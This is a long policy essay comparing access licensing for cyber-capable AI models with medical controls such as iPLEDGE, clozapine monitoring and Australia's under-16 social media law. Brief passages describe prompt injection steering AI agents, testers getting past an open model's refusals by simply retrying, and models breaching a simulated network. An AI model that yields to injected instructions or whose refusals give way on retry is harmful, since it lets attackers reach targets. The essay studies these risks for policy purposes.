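The main theorem gives conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable rule. The loss has to be smooth and strongly convex, roughly meaning that it changes gradually and curves upwards like a bowl. The population must also respond only mildly. If β measures the smoothness, γ the curvature and ε the strength of the response, retraining converges to a single stable rule when:

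ε < γ/β

Perdomo and colleagues also show that, under similar conditions, this rule is close to the optimal one. If any condition fails, retraining may never settle. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that this approach makes assumptions about how smoothly the population moves, whereas most models of strategic behaviour start from what each person wants.

Whether a regulator's cut-off settles depends on how strongly applicants respond to it, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that genuine professionals have at least 50 points, and that each year every applicant inflates their score by 40 per cent of the previous cut-off. A regulator that starts at 50 has to raise the cut-off to 70, 78 and then about 81, and it eventually settles near 83. If applicants inflated their scores by the whole of the previous cut-off, the regulator would have to raise it to 100, 150,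 200 and so on without limit.

The regulator could also keep switching between strict and relaxed checks. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the population flips whenever the rule crosses a threshold, so retraining alternates between two extremes forever. A licensing authority might do the same if strict checks reduced misuse, it relaxed them because misuse was low, and misuse then returned.

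Two of the theory's assumptions fit AI access poorly. The first is that outcomes are known for everyone the rule applies to. Retraining requires this data, but a company has none for the people it refuses. The second is that the same rule always produces the same population. Attackers learn from earlier attempts and get better tools, so a rule that worked one year might fail the next even if it hasn't changed.

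### Australia's minimum age for social media

Age-based access laws give some evidence of how people respond in practice. Age is one of Spence's indices, but a website receives only a typed date or a photograph, and a user can alter either.

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty, but according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026), companies can be penalized up to A$109.2 million. In the first figures, published in *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, reported that platforms had removed access to 4.7 million accounts by mid-December.

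The number of accounts does not show how many children have left, because one child can hold several accounts and open new ones. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) is more informative because it surveyed parents and 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before or around the time the law took effect, and again in March and April 2026.

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with their own account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
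| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who had used Reddit (restricted) | 6.1% | 9.4% |
| Children who had used Pinterest (not restricted) | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Children who had used BeReal (not restricted) | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About seven in ten of the children who had an account beforehand still had one. Use fell by less than ownership because children can watch some platforms without logging in, or use a relative's or friend's account. Similarly, AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reported in June that 78 per cent of under-16s still had access, according to a commercial survey by the research firm Pureprofile.

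The children's most common reason for still having an account was that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, rather than deception. Of the 357 who gave reasons, 50 per cent gave this one, 37 per cent had an account that listed them as 16 or older, 18 per cent said the platform's check had got their age wrong, and 11 per cent had help from a parent. (Children could give more than one reason.) In Spence's terms, qualifying could not separate the groups because it took many of the children no effort. These figures do not show that few children would deceive a stricter check, because eSafety suggests that they may have had little need to deceive the platforms.

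The evidence that the law pushed children to other platforms is weaker. More children used Pinterest, BeReal and Reddit, but the survey had no comparison group outside the law's reach, and eSafety says it cannot tell whether children moved because of the law or because tastes changed. Parents' awareness fell only among parents of girls and of younger children. If the law caused this, it would be a troubling side effect. A child who is not supposed to have an account has a reason to hide it from the person best placed to help. An AI company could likewise lose track of people who move to another supplier or use a colleague's account.

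Some of the failures came from how platforms ran their tests. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from March, found that some platforms had let under-16s repeat the same age check until they passed. Even a test that wrongly passes an ineligible person only 5 per cent of the time gives that person a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, if its errors are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Anthropic lets refused applicants to its cyber programme reapply after seven days. This is fair to honest people who left out a document, but the company needs to link each new application to the earlier ones.

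Enforcement seems to have improved since the survey. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* announced in March that the regulator was gathering evidence about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Meta (2026), which owns the first two, said it had removed access to more than 750,000 under-16 accounts by the end of June. Smalley (2026), in *Under pressure from Australia*, reported that the total had doubled by November. Reuters' *Australia says strong-arming social media firms is starting to work* (2026) reported that the communications minister, Anika Wells, credited tougher penalties. She may be right, but the number of removals would also rise if the same children kept opening new accounts. Only another survey can show how many children under 16 still have accounts.

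The wording of the legal duty probably also matters. eSafety says that finding under-16s on a platform does not prove a breach, because it must show in court that the company failed to take reasonable steps. The US order against Anthropic was at the other extreme and set no acceptable error rate. A licence could avoid both extremes by stating how many ineligible users a gatekeeper may admit and having an independent party measure how many it does admit.

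Since 25 July 2025, Britain has required sites that carry pornography to check visitors' ages. Recorded British visits to the largest sites dropped steeply in the first weeks, while some sites without checks gained visitors. The drop combines children whom the checks kept out, adults who did not want to prove their age, and people whose visits no longer appear to come from Britain. A regulator assessing compliance needs to know the size of each group, but traffic figures show only the total.

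Neither country's experience transfers directly to a cyber licence. Social media platforms have millions of young users who gain a good deal from staying with their friends online, and almost nobody vets them individually. A company that admits a few thousand organisations can vet each one, but its impostors may have far more money and patience than underage social media users.

### Patients who misreport

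Medicine is more vulnerable to these problems than the example of trastuzumab suggests, because doctors prescribe many drugs largely on the basis of what patients tell them. Patients can exaggerate pain to get opioids or describe the symptoms of attention deficit disorder to get stimulants. If one doctor refuses, they can look for a more willing one. US states therefore run databases that let prescribers and pharmacists see which controlled drugs a patient has already received.

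Some British online pharmacies, for example, supplied weight-loss drugs to customers who had typed their own height and weight into a form. In February 2025 the General Pharmaceutical Council, which regulates British pharmacies, told online pharmacies to verify those details independently, for instance in a video consultation or with the patient's doctor. The change did not affect who was eligible for the drugs.

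One programme can combine test results with users' promises. In the US, patients who could become pregnant must take laboratory pregnancy tests and promise to use contraception if they want the acne drug isotretinoin. The laboratory can't check whether they keep that promise. Some still become pregnant while taking the drug.

The contrast between medicine and AI holds for companion diagnostics but not for prescribing in general. A patient can't easily fake a tumour sample for HER2 testing, and a HER2-negative patient has little reason to try, because the drug probably would not help. Patients with borderline results do sometimes seek a second test or a doctor willing to prescribe off-label, but they mostly bear the risk themselves. Opioids lack both protections, since doctors cannot measure pain directly and people can misuse or sell the pills. A cyber licence is closer to opioid control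 than to HER2 testing, so regulators would benefit from studying how well prescription databases have worked before they copy the rules for companion diagnostics.

### What costly verification deters

Defenders of verified access can accept all this and still argue that checks are worthwhile. Unlike intelligence services, most people who might misuse a model act on impulse or for small gains, and a passport check, a security key and a week's wait would put many of them off. Spence's model supports this, as the example of the casual misuser shows. The Australian results also offer mild support, since account ownership fell by ten percentage points even though half of the remaining account holders said a platform had never checked them. Nobody appears to have measured how much misuse the AI companies' checks deter, which would be hard because people who are put off do not usually apply.

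How much this helps depends on who causes the harm. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model: 95 are casual misusers who would each cause $1 million of harm on average, and five are well-funded attackers who would each cause $100 million.

| | Open access | With costly verification |
|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers with access | 95 | 0 |
| Well-funded attackers with access | 5 | 4 |
| Expected harm | $595 million | $400 million |

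The company could truthfully report that verification stops 96 of the 100 malicious users, but it prevents only a third of the harm. Preventing that $195 million of harm may still justify the checks, but the average harm per malicious user who gets in rises from about $6 million to $100 million. A regulator who relied on the average harm from past cases of casual misuse would badly underestimate the harm that remains.

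Costly verification does not stop insiders or organisations that can afford a convincing front. A security tester who works for a reputable firm and plans to sell access to a client's network qualifies as easily as an honest colleague, because the papers, the job and the client's permission are all real. Raising the cost of an application does not separate the two. The firm can limit what each employee may do, review the logs and have a second person approve risky work, but these measures all depend on watching how people use the model after they have passed the test.

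## Users and uses that change after the test

An approval can go out of date even when the applicant is honest and the verifier makes no mistake. The person may change, as when an adult who passes a mental health screening for a companion app in January has a first manic episode in March. Someone else may take over the account. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using access keys stolen from customers to reach its hosted OpenAI models and make harmful images. The use may also change. A security tester with one client's permission may use the model to test that client's supplier, which never agreed to a test.

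The model can change too. Two later OpenAI models broke into the AISI network that an earlier one had failed to breach, so approvals granted for the earlier model may be out of date for its successors, even though the approved users have done nothing different.

Retesting users can detect changes in their health or employment. It detects a stolen account only if the thief has to take the test, and it reveals little about what users do between tests.

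### How often to retest

A simple model gives an idea of how quickly approvals go out of date. Suppose that each month 2 per cent of the users who are still eligible stop being eligible, that nobody regains eligibility and that a retest finds everyone who has lapsed. Then:

share of approvals out of date after t months = 1 − 0.98ᵗ

After a year the share is between 21 and 22 per cent. It reaches 5 per cent after about eleven weeks, so a regulator that wanted to keep it below 5 per cent would have to retest roughly every ten weeks. But at each retest the verifier might refuse someone who still qualifies. The last column is based on a 1 per cent chance of such a refusal at each test, independent of the other tests.

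| Retest every | Out of date just before the retest | Average over the interval | Eligible users wrongly refused at least once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 2.0% | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 10 weeks | 4.5% | 2.3% | 5.1% |
| 6 months | 11.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 12 months | 21.5% | 11.2% | 1.0% |

The regulator would have to say which share its limit applies to. If users' renewal dates are spread evenly through the year, the share of users who are out of date on any given day equals the average, and retesting every five months would keep that below 5 per cent.

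The model leaves out a good deal, including differences in how quickly people lapse. If four-fifths of users are permanent staff who lapse at 0.5 per cent a month and the rest are contractors who lapse at 8 per cent, the starting average is still 2 per cent. To keep the lapsed share of each group below 5 per cent, the regulator could wait ten months to retest the staff but would have to retest the contractors every two and a half weeks. Lapses also come in clusters. A firm that closes makes its whole security team ineligible on the same day, and a new AI model can put every approval in doubt at once.

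Scheduled tests can miss short-lived changes. A two-week crisis has a one-in-five chance of coinciding with a test held every ten weeks. The share of lapsed approvals also doesn't measure harm, since a tester who has retired counts the same as one who is angry about having just lost their job. For sudden changes, a duty to report probably works better than frequent retests. OpenAI's biology terms already require customers to report material changes, and an employer can report a dismissal the same day, while a scheduled test might not detect it for weeks.

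### A companion test repeated during treatment

Medicine has ways of dealing with test results that go out of date. The FDA definition of a companion diagnostic includes tests that monitor patients during treatment. A recent approval goes further by requiring a change in the tumour during one treatment before another can start.

Camizestrant, which the FDA approved on 4 September 2026, treats a common type of advanced breast cancer that grows in response to oestrogen. Patients usually start on an aromatase inhibitor, which lowers oestrogen, together with a second drug. Some tumours then acquire mutations in the ESR1 gene that keep the oestrogen receptor switched on without the hormone. According to Pharmacy Times (2026), fewer than 5 per cent of patients have such a mutation when doctors diagnose metastatic disease, but nearly 40 per cent acquire one by the time the cancer has progressed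 on an aromatase inhibitor. A patient who correctly tests negative at diagnosis may therefore have a mutation a year later.

Caffrey (2026) reports in *FDA Approves Camizestrant for ER+, HER2– mBC With ESR1 Mutations* that investigators in the main camizestrant trial repeated a blood test every two to three months. They tested 3,256 patients and randomised 315 who had an ESR1 mutation but whose cancer had not visibly progressed. Patients who switched to camizestrant went a median of 16.0 months before their cancer progressed or they died, compared with 9.2 months for those who stayed on the aromatase inhibitor.

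The FDA's advisers had nevertheless voted 6 to 3 against the drug in April. They accepted that the blood test found the change early, but the trial had not shown that patients live longer if they switch then instead of waiting until a scan shows the cancer growing. The same doubt applies to retesting AI users, because detecting a change early helps only if the response to it helps. Suspending a companion app as soon as its user becomes manic might protect that person, or it might remove the one thing they were still talking to.

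### Isotretinoin and iPLEDGE

The acne drug isotretinoin is a closer comparison because its safety programme can stop the supply when a patient's status changes. The programme, iPLEDGE, replaced a looser one called SMART in 2005 and 2006. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* describes the original rules, which required everyone in the chain, including wholesalers and male patients, to register in one system. A woman needed two negative pregnancy tests before her first supply and had to name two forms of contraception. Each month she needed another negative test and had to name her contraceptives again. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* adds that patients may declare complete abstinence instead of naming contraceptives, and that the precautions start at least 30 days before treatment and end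 30 days after it. The pharmacist must get authorisation from the system before dispensing.

The FDA has since relaxed some of these rules, through changes approved on 9 February 2026 and described in its *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*. Prescribers may let patients test themselves at home during and after treatment, but tests before treatment must still be done in a medical setting. A patient who misses the seven-day window for collecting a prescription can repeat the test at once, whereas the old rules could require a 19-day wait. Doctors no longer have to document monthly counselling for patients who cannot become pregnant.

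Home testing makes the result easier to fake, so prescribers have to set up procedures against misreading and falsification. The FDA had tolerated home tests for some years before it changed the rule. It planned for the changes to take effect in August but postponed them to 15 November to allow more testing of the computer system, according to its *Implementation for iPLEDGE REMS Modifications Delayed Until November* (2026). A botched system change in December 2021 had locked many patients and doctors out of their accounts and interrupted treatment. In late November the agency also ordered similar changes for thalidomide and two related cancer drugs, according to OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026).

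### Whether repeated tests prevented exposed pregnancies

There is only weak evidence that tying supply to a test prevents exposed pregnancies. Before iPLEDGE began, the US health system Kaiser Permanente linked each supply of isotretinoin to a documented pregnancy test. *A risk management program aimed at preventing fetal exposure to isotretinoin* (2006) found that more patients took the tests afterwards, but the share of patients with an exposed pregnancy was 0.21 per cent before and 0.23 per cent after. The most common cause was that patients had not used two methods of contraception.

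*The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (Shin, Cheetham and colleagues, 2011) compared iPLEDGE with SMART among 8,344 Kaiser patients. Pregnancies exposed to isotretinoin fell from 3.11 per 1,000 courses of treatment under SMART to 2.67 under iPLEDGE, a difference that chance could easily explain. There were only 29 such pregnancies, so the adjusted estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of almost two-thirds to a rise of about 60 per cent. The study does not show how either programme compares with having no restrictions.

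National reports look more encouraging. The Harvard Gazette describes an analysis of reports to the FDA in which pregnancies peaked at 768 in 2006 and settled at between 218 and 310 a year after 2011. But the reports are not a full count, and the programme may have brought more cases to light in its first year because it had just begun to register every patient. *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age*, a German study, estimated 3.5 to 6.7 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 users, similar to the rates in the United States and Canada. French estimates were below 1 per 1,000. The studies counted pregnancies in different ways, so their results cannot be used to rank the countries' programmes.

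This may be partly because a pregnancy test shows whether a patient is pregnant today, while the risk depends on what she does over the following month, with the drug already in her cupboard. A positive result can stop the next supply and shorten the exposure, but only after the exposure has begun. Requiring security testers to prove each month that they still have a job would have the same weakness. It would end access for those who had left, but do little about what they did with the model in the meantime.

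### When one account has many uses

Isotretinoin has only a few uses. A licence can state an indication for a drug because a doctor prescribes it for a condition and the patient takes it for that condition. A general-purpose model has no such limit. Within one conversation, an approved tester might ask it to tidy up a report, find a flaw in the client's server and then write an attack on a machine the client does not own. Only the last request is forbidden, though its wording may not show that. The tester can also pass an attack script to a colleague who never took the eligibility test but can run it just as easily.

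Even makers of narrow products have trouble keeping them within their stated purpose. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) studied seven AI medical products in its AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the regulator try out rules together. One was TORTUS, which turns a doctor's conversation with a patient into clinical notes. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), about 39 per cent of real-world notes contained material outside the product's intended purpose when its guardrails were off, compared with 20 per cent when they were on. It is unclear which control produced the improvement, because one guardrail, designed to stop people manipulating the system, made no significant difference in real use, where doctors were not trying to manipulate it.

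Doctors often have good reason to prescribe drugs off-label, since companies seldom run trials for every rare disease or age group, and defenders of a looser AI licence can point to this practice. But a clinician who isn't taking the drug decides that the off-label use is worth the risk. That clinician has examined the patient and can lose a professional licence or be sued. An AI user acts as both prescriber and patient, makes the decision many times a day and usually records no reasons for it.

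A security tester might claim the same discretion as a doctor to depart from the approved use. The claim has some force for harmless departures, such as using the model to tidy up a report. A licence that forbade these would be silly. The claim is much weaker where the risk falls on a third party, such as the owner of another machine, whom the tester has no duty to examine or consult. A sensible indication would therefore restrict only the dangerous functions.

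### Agents that act for other people

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make it harder to say who the user is. Suppose a company approves 75 testers, and each sets up an agent that takes requests from 20 colleagues in other departments. The licence still lists 75 people, but another 1,500 can steer the model. Strangers may also be able to steer it through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads.

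The person who holds an AI agent's account, the person who instructs it and the person who benefits may all be different, and one agent can pass work to another until nobody knows who made the original request. Drugs have no real equivalent, because even when a relative collects a patient's prescription, the pharmacist knows whom the doctor prescribed it for.

The licence would have to specify who must be eligible. The strictest rule would require everyone who can instruct the agent to pass the test, which would rule out many useful services. A less strict rule would let anyone make a request but require an approved person to authorise each dangerous step, much as a pharmacist needs authorisation for each supply of isotretinoin. This would require the agent to carry a record of who made the request, who approved the step and which target they approved, and the developer's system to refuse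 any step without that record.

### When users stop checking

An approved person who signs off each step protects others only while paying attention. Participants in the AI Airlock's workshops observed that users may scrutinise a system less as it proves reliable. MHRA concluded that human oversight can weaken over a product's life and that makers should not treat it as a fixed safeguard. The observation was the participants' judgement, and the programme did not measure the decline.

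Doctors could still plausibly check the output less carefully over time. TORTUS had a real-world precision of 0.989, so roughly 11 outputs in 1,000 were wrong. If a doctor catches 90 per cent of the errors at first, about one in 1,000 outputs gets through with an error. If the doctor later skims the notes and catches half, more than five do. Neither a new product test nor a retest of the doctor would reveal the problem, because the software and the doctor's qualifications have not changed.

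Participants suggested tracking how long users spend on a review and how much they edit. Both measures are indirect, since a careful expert may read quickly and find nothing to correct. A more direct method would be to plant a few known errors and count how many each user catches, as airports do by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray screeners' feeds. The licensing authority could then suspend an approver who keeps missing them, even if that person is certified.

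### Watching requests instead of testing people

If people, accounts and uses can all change between tests, a company might do better to monitor users continuously. Automated monitoring can detect a tester who moves to an unfamiliar target or an account that is suddenly used at night from another country. Because there are no gaps between checks, a two-week crisis is no harder to detect than a two-year one, provided the user writes something that reveals it.

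Monitoring has an error rate too, which applies to every request. If 5,000 approved users each send 100 requests a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, staff would have about 50 false alarms a day to investigate. With 100 million users sending 10 requests each, the same monitor would raise 100,000 false alarms a day, and a person might read a stranger's private conversation to investigate each one.

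Monitoring also reduces privacy in a different way from a one-time test such as a passport check, because it creates a running record of the user's work or state of mind. A security team's record may list unfixed weaknesses that anyone who stole it could exploit. People in distress may hold back if they think someone is reading. Shorter retention and review by the customer reduce these risks, but they also make misuse harder to investigate.

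Good monitoring might seem to make the licensed group unnecessary. If the company judged every request on its content and treated all users alike, it would be controlling requests and no longer licensing anyone. The group still matters as long as the same request gets a different answer depending on who sends it, and there is a sound reason for such a difference:

odds that a requester is malicious = odds before the request × how much likelier a malicious user is to send it

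Suppose malicious users are 20 times as likely as honest ones to send a particular request. If 1 in 1,000 members of the public is malicious, about 1 in 50 of those who send the request will be. If verification has lowered the share to 1 in 100,000, only about 1 in 5,000 verified users who send it will be malicious. The company could reasonably help a verified user and refuse an unverified one. Monitoring cannot replace the network owner's permission, the remaining piece of evidence, because that permission exists outside the conversation.

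The likely result is a mixed system in which group membership determines what a user can normally do and monitoring determines when to stop them. Regulators could still call this a licence, but its safety would depend more on the monitor than on the admission test, so they would have to examine the monitor's error rates as closely as the test's.

### Agreeing model updates in advance

Retesting and monitoring users do not deal with changes to the model. Medical regulators have a tool for frequently updated software, the predetermined change control plan. The maker lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result would be acceptable, and the regulator reviews the list with the original application. FDA explains in its August order on hybridisation tests that the maker can then make the listed changes without the new submission that a significant change would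 normally require. UK rules do not yet formally provide for these plans, and MHRA recommends guidance on how far the plans may go.

For the hypothetical cyber licence, a plan could cover a retrained misuse filter that has to block at least as many attacks as the old one, or a faster version of the model that stays within the licence's limit on success in attack tests. Such a plan would suit changes whose effects the developer can predict, but it would work poorly for a new generation of models, because the developer can't list unexpected abilities in advance. MHRA's participants met a milder version of this problem with products that rely on another company's general-purpose model, because a product's behaviour can then shift in ways that are hard to tie to any particular update.

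The limits in the plan also need care. MHRA repeatedly found that statistical significance differs from clinical importance. If a model's success rate on simple attacks rose from 10 to 10.5 per cent over 100,000 attempts with each version, the rise would be highly significant but probably unimportant. If an update took it from no successes to two in 20 attempts at disabling a power grid, a standard test would not find the difference significant, but no sensible regulator would ignore it. As well as limiting each update, the plan should cap the total change since the last full review, because ten updates that each add two percentage points add 20 in total.

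When an update exceeds the plan, the regulator has to decide whether the people already approved should have the new model. In the meantime, the developer could keep the old version running for them so that the defenders who rely on it don't lose access.

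## Wrongful exclusion and unlicensed substitutes

Defenders whom a verifier wrongly refuses have no old version to fall back on, so they go without the model. The people who depend on them, such as a hospital's patients, are also worse off. Some refused users will switch to a different model, which is as easy for dangerous users as for honest ones.

### Who gets refused

Some honest applicants are much more likely to fail than others. A check that starts with a government photo ID excludes anyone without one, such as a refugee who fled without papers. Independent researchers may excel at finding flaws, but Anthropic and OpenAI largely reserve their most permissive access for organisations. A small firm may do the same work as a large one but lack the certificates to document it. Security teams in a country that a scheme does not serve can do nothing to qualify, as defenders in allied countries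 found in June.

Nobody appears to have published rates of wrongful refusal for any of these groups. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative in launching Fable 5, so some legitimate security work might go to a weaker model. Her statement doesn't show how large this problem is or which honest users it affects.

A single overall rate would not show this either. The figures below are invented and cover only genuine applicants.

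| | Genuine applicants | Wrongly refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large organisations | 6,000 | 60 | 1% |
| Small firms | 3,000 | 300 | 10% |
| Independent researchers | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Total | 10,000 | 660 | 6.6% |

The company could truthfully report that it admits 93 per cent of genuine applicants, even though independent researchers, who make up a tenth of the applicants, receive 45 per cent of the wrongful refusals. The table also omits people who never applied because they saw that they lacked the right document. An auditor could find these differences by recruiting genuine defenders from each group, including people who had not planned to apply, and counting how many are admitted.

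The harm from a refusal also varies. A bank with a large security department can work around one, while a clinic with one IT technician may have no other way to find the flaws in its systems. The earlier calculation of when testing is worthwhile assumed the same average benefit for every honest user, so it understates the loss if the test tends to refuse the users who would gain most.

Applying to a second company helps a wrongly refused applicant only if the two companies' tests make different mistakes. If each company wrongly refuses 10 per cent of honest applicants, and their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent fail both tests. If both refuse the same people for lacking a passport, 10 per cent fail both.

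The risk of losing access can burden foreign users even while they still have it. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, a technology industry source said that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought the US government could switch it off. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that companies would have to plan for part of their system suddenly becoming unavailable, though he acknowledged that the June order might be a one-off. A hospital abroad that keeps a second system ready for this reason spends money on it even if it is never refused access.

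### Clozapine and the end of a compulsory check

The FDA recently had to decide whether compulsory blood counts for patients taking clozapine were still worth the burden. Doctors generally consider clozapine the most effective antipsychotic for people whose schizophrenia has not responded to other drugs. It is also approved for some patients at recurrent risk of suicide. But it can cause severe neutropenia, a steep fall in the white blood cells that fight infection, and the resulting infections can kill. Regular blood counts can reveal the fall early enough for doctors to intervene.

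HealthDay's *FDA Makes Access to Clozapine Easier for Patients With Schizophrenia* reports that patients had blood tests every week at first, then every two weeks and then every month, and that the results went into a database pharmacists could consult. The drug's strict REMS required pharmacists to check a patient's enrolment and blood count before dispensing it.

The FDA approved clozapine in 1989, and for years each manufacturer ran its own patient registry. According to FDA's *Information on Clozapine*, the agency replaced these with a single shared REMS in September 2015. Within two months, problems with the new system led the agency to extend the deadlines for doctors and pharmacies, partly to keep patients from losing their supply. By September 2023 the agency was no longer enforcing some of the requirements, and it began a full review.

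FDA (2025) explained in a safety communication that its review asked whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether health professionals now knew more about it, and how far they monitored blood counts. The agency drew on published research, reports of adverse events and new studies that together covered 20 years of data from different health systems. The risk had not gone away, and it is greatest in the first 18 weeks and never reaches zero. However, prescribers seemed to understand it much better than in 1989. The agency's outside advisers agreed in November 2024 that patients still needed blood tests, but no longer thought the REMS paperwork and training were necessary. The FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in the programme on 24 February 2025 and formally removed it on 13 June.

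The evidence that the clozapine programme kept people from treatment is weaker than the evidence that doctors had learned to manage the risk. Patients and caregivers testified at the advisers' hearing that the REMS could sometimes impede access, and FDA expects access to improve without it. This testimony is good evidence that the problem occurred, but the agency gave no estimate of how many people missed doses or never started the drug. A register of enrolled patients could not have supplied one, because it omits patients whose doctors found the programme too much trouble. Reports of drug harms would not supply one either, because a doctor may report a fatal infection caused by clozapine, but nobody files a report when someone who was never offered the drug dies by suicide.

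The FDA removed only the compulsory check at the pharmacy. It kept the warning on the label and still recommends the same blood tests. ASCP, a professional society for specialists in psychiatric drugs, noted that prescribers can now decide based on what is best for each patient. If someone misses a blood test, for example, the doctor can weigh the risk of prescribing another week's tablets against the risk of a relapse without them. Whether this proves safe will depend on how many doctors keep testing now that pharmacists no longer require it.

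An AI regulator could copy this approach by reviewing each part of a restriction separately. It might find that testers still need the network owner's permission but no longer need to prove it at every login, because their employers now keep good records. To find this out, it would have to follow both refused and admitted applicants from the start. Otherwise, its only evidence of the harm of exclusion would be testimony.

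Timing would be harder, because the clozapine review took 17 months from its announcement to the end of enforcement, and an AI developer might replace the restricted model several times in that period. If each restriction expired after a set time, perhaps six months, the regulator would have to justify keeping it. A needed restriction might then lapse because the regulator was slow, so the law could allow one short extension. Before lifting a check on a cyber model, the regulator should also ask for stronger evidence than the FDA did, because a mistake would harm people other than the user. It could at least reimpose the check on a hosted model if misuse rose.

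### Access and competition in security

A security firm that is refused access may also lack a tool its competitors have. Axios pointed out that security companies long competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and that access to models now counts as well. Anthropic accepts a recent credit for finding a published software flaw as evidence from applicants to its middle tier. Newcomers have to earn their first credit without the model, so an early advantage may grow as approved firms use it to earn more.

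AI companies also compete with some of the firms they vet. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which includes Mythos 5, and OpenAI also sells security products. Either company could favor its own products by denying or delaying a rival's access to the underlying model, which economists call foreclosure. Nobody appears to have shown that this has happened. But without figures on who applied and how long each decision took, a rival could not easily tell whether it was refused for commercial reasons or out of caution.

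The companies can fairly reply that the alternative to selective access may be no release at all. Anthropic might have kept Mythos Preview to itself if it had been unable to choose its first partners. Firms outside the programme also gained something from the limited release, because they use the browsers and operating systems that the partners were repairing.

This reply justifies some selection, but not every method of selection. A company can publish its criteria, decide applications within a fixed time and let an independent verifier choose between competitors without releasing the model to everyone. The threat of no release also becomes less convincing once the company has built a business on selling access. For the first few weeks of an unusually dangerous model, a hand-picked list may be the best anyone can do. After six months, the company should be able to explain why one testing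 firm is on the list and a similar one is not.

Government selection can also distort competition. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association told Axios that the June controls had "a flavor of picking winners and losers". The White House defended them as an attempt to balance innovation and national security.

### Models that anyone can download

Someone refused a hosted AI model may be able to use an open-weight model instead, whereas a patient refused trastuzumab cannot make the antibody at home. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that others can run and alter the models. The largest models need far more memory than a home computer has, but people can rent the necessary machines or pay a hosting company.

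Two research groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July that the best open model AISI had tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assessed a later version, GLM-5.3, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines several cyber tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured the gap in general ability by taking the leading open models' scores on 3 December and finding when a public closed model had first reached them.

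| Source | Open model and type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, attacks on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, index of cyber tests | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the leading US open model, general ability | 177 days |

These figures depend on the date and the test used. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers can train towards tests they have seen, so a regulator should prefer private tests. AI companies may also have stronger unreleased models, as Raschka notes, so their own lead could be longer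 than any of these figures.

Open models are also cheap to misuse. AISI estimated that a long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again a few times. DeepSeek cannot ban a user who runs a private copy or see what that person does with it.

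### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to make its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers before releasing it. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the company had removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and from the practice environments used in later training, while keeping the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want a publicly downloadable model to advance the state of the art in hacking.

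Moonshot used its own test, in which models find and exploit software flaws, to measure the effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

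Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model still solved far more than its predecessor. Finding flaws in programs takes much the same skill as writing or repairing programs, so a developer probably can't remove the ability to find flaws without also weakening the model's programming. Someone with the weights could also train the model further on the missing material. An attacker who wanted an open model could instead choose DeepSeek's, which did better on Moonshot's own test.

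The Kimi models' cyberattack ability improved very quickly. In July, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 had scored 32.2 per cent in a comparison where the top US models averaged 76.2. In December, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) found that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before, although neither model completed the hardest one.

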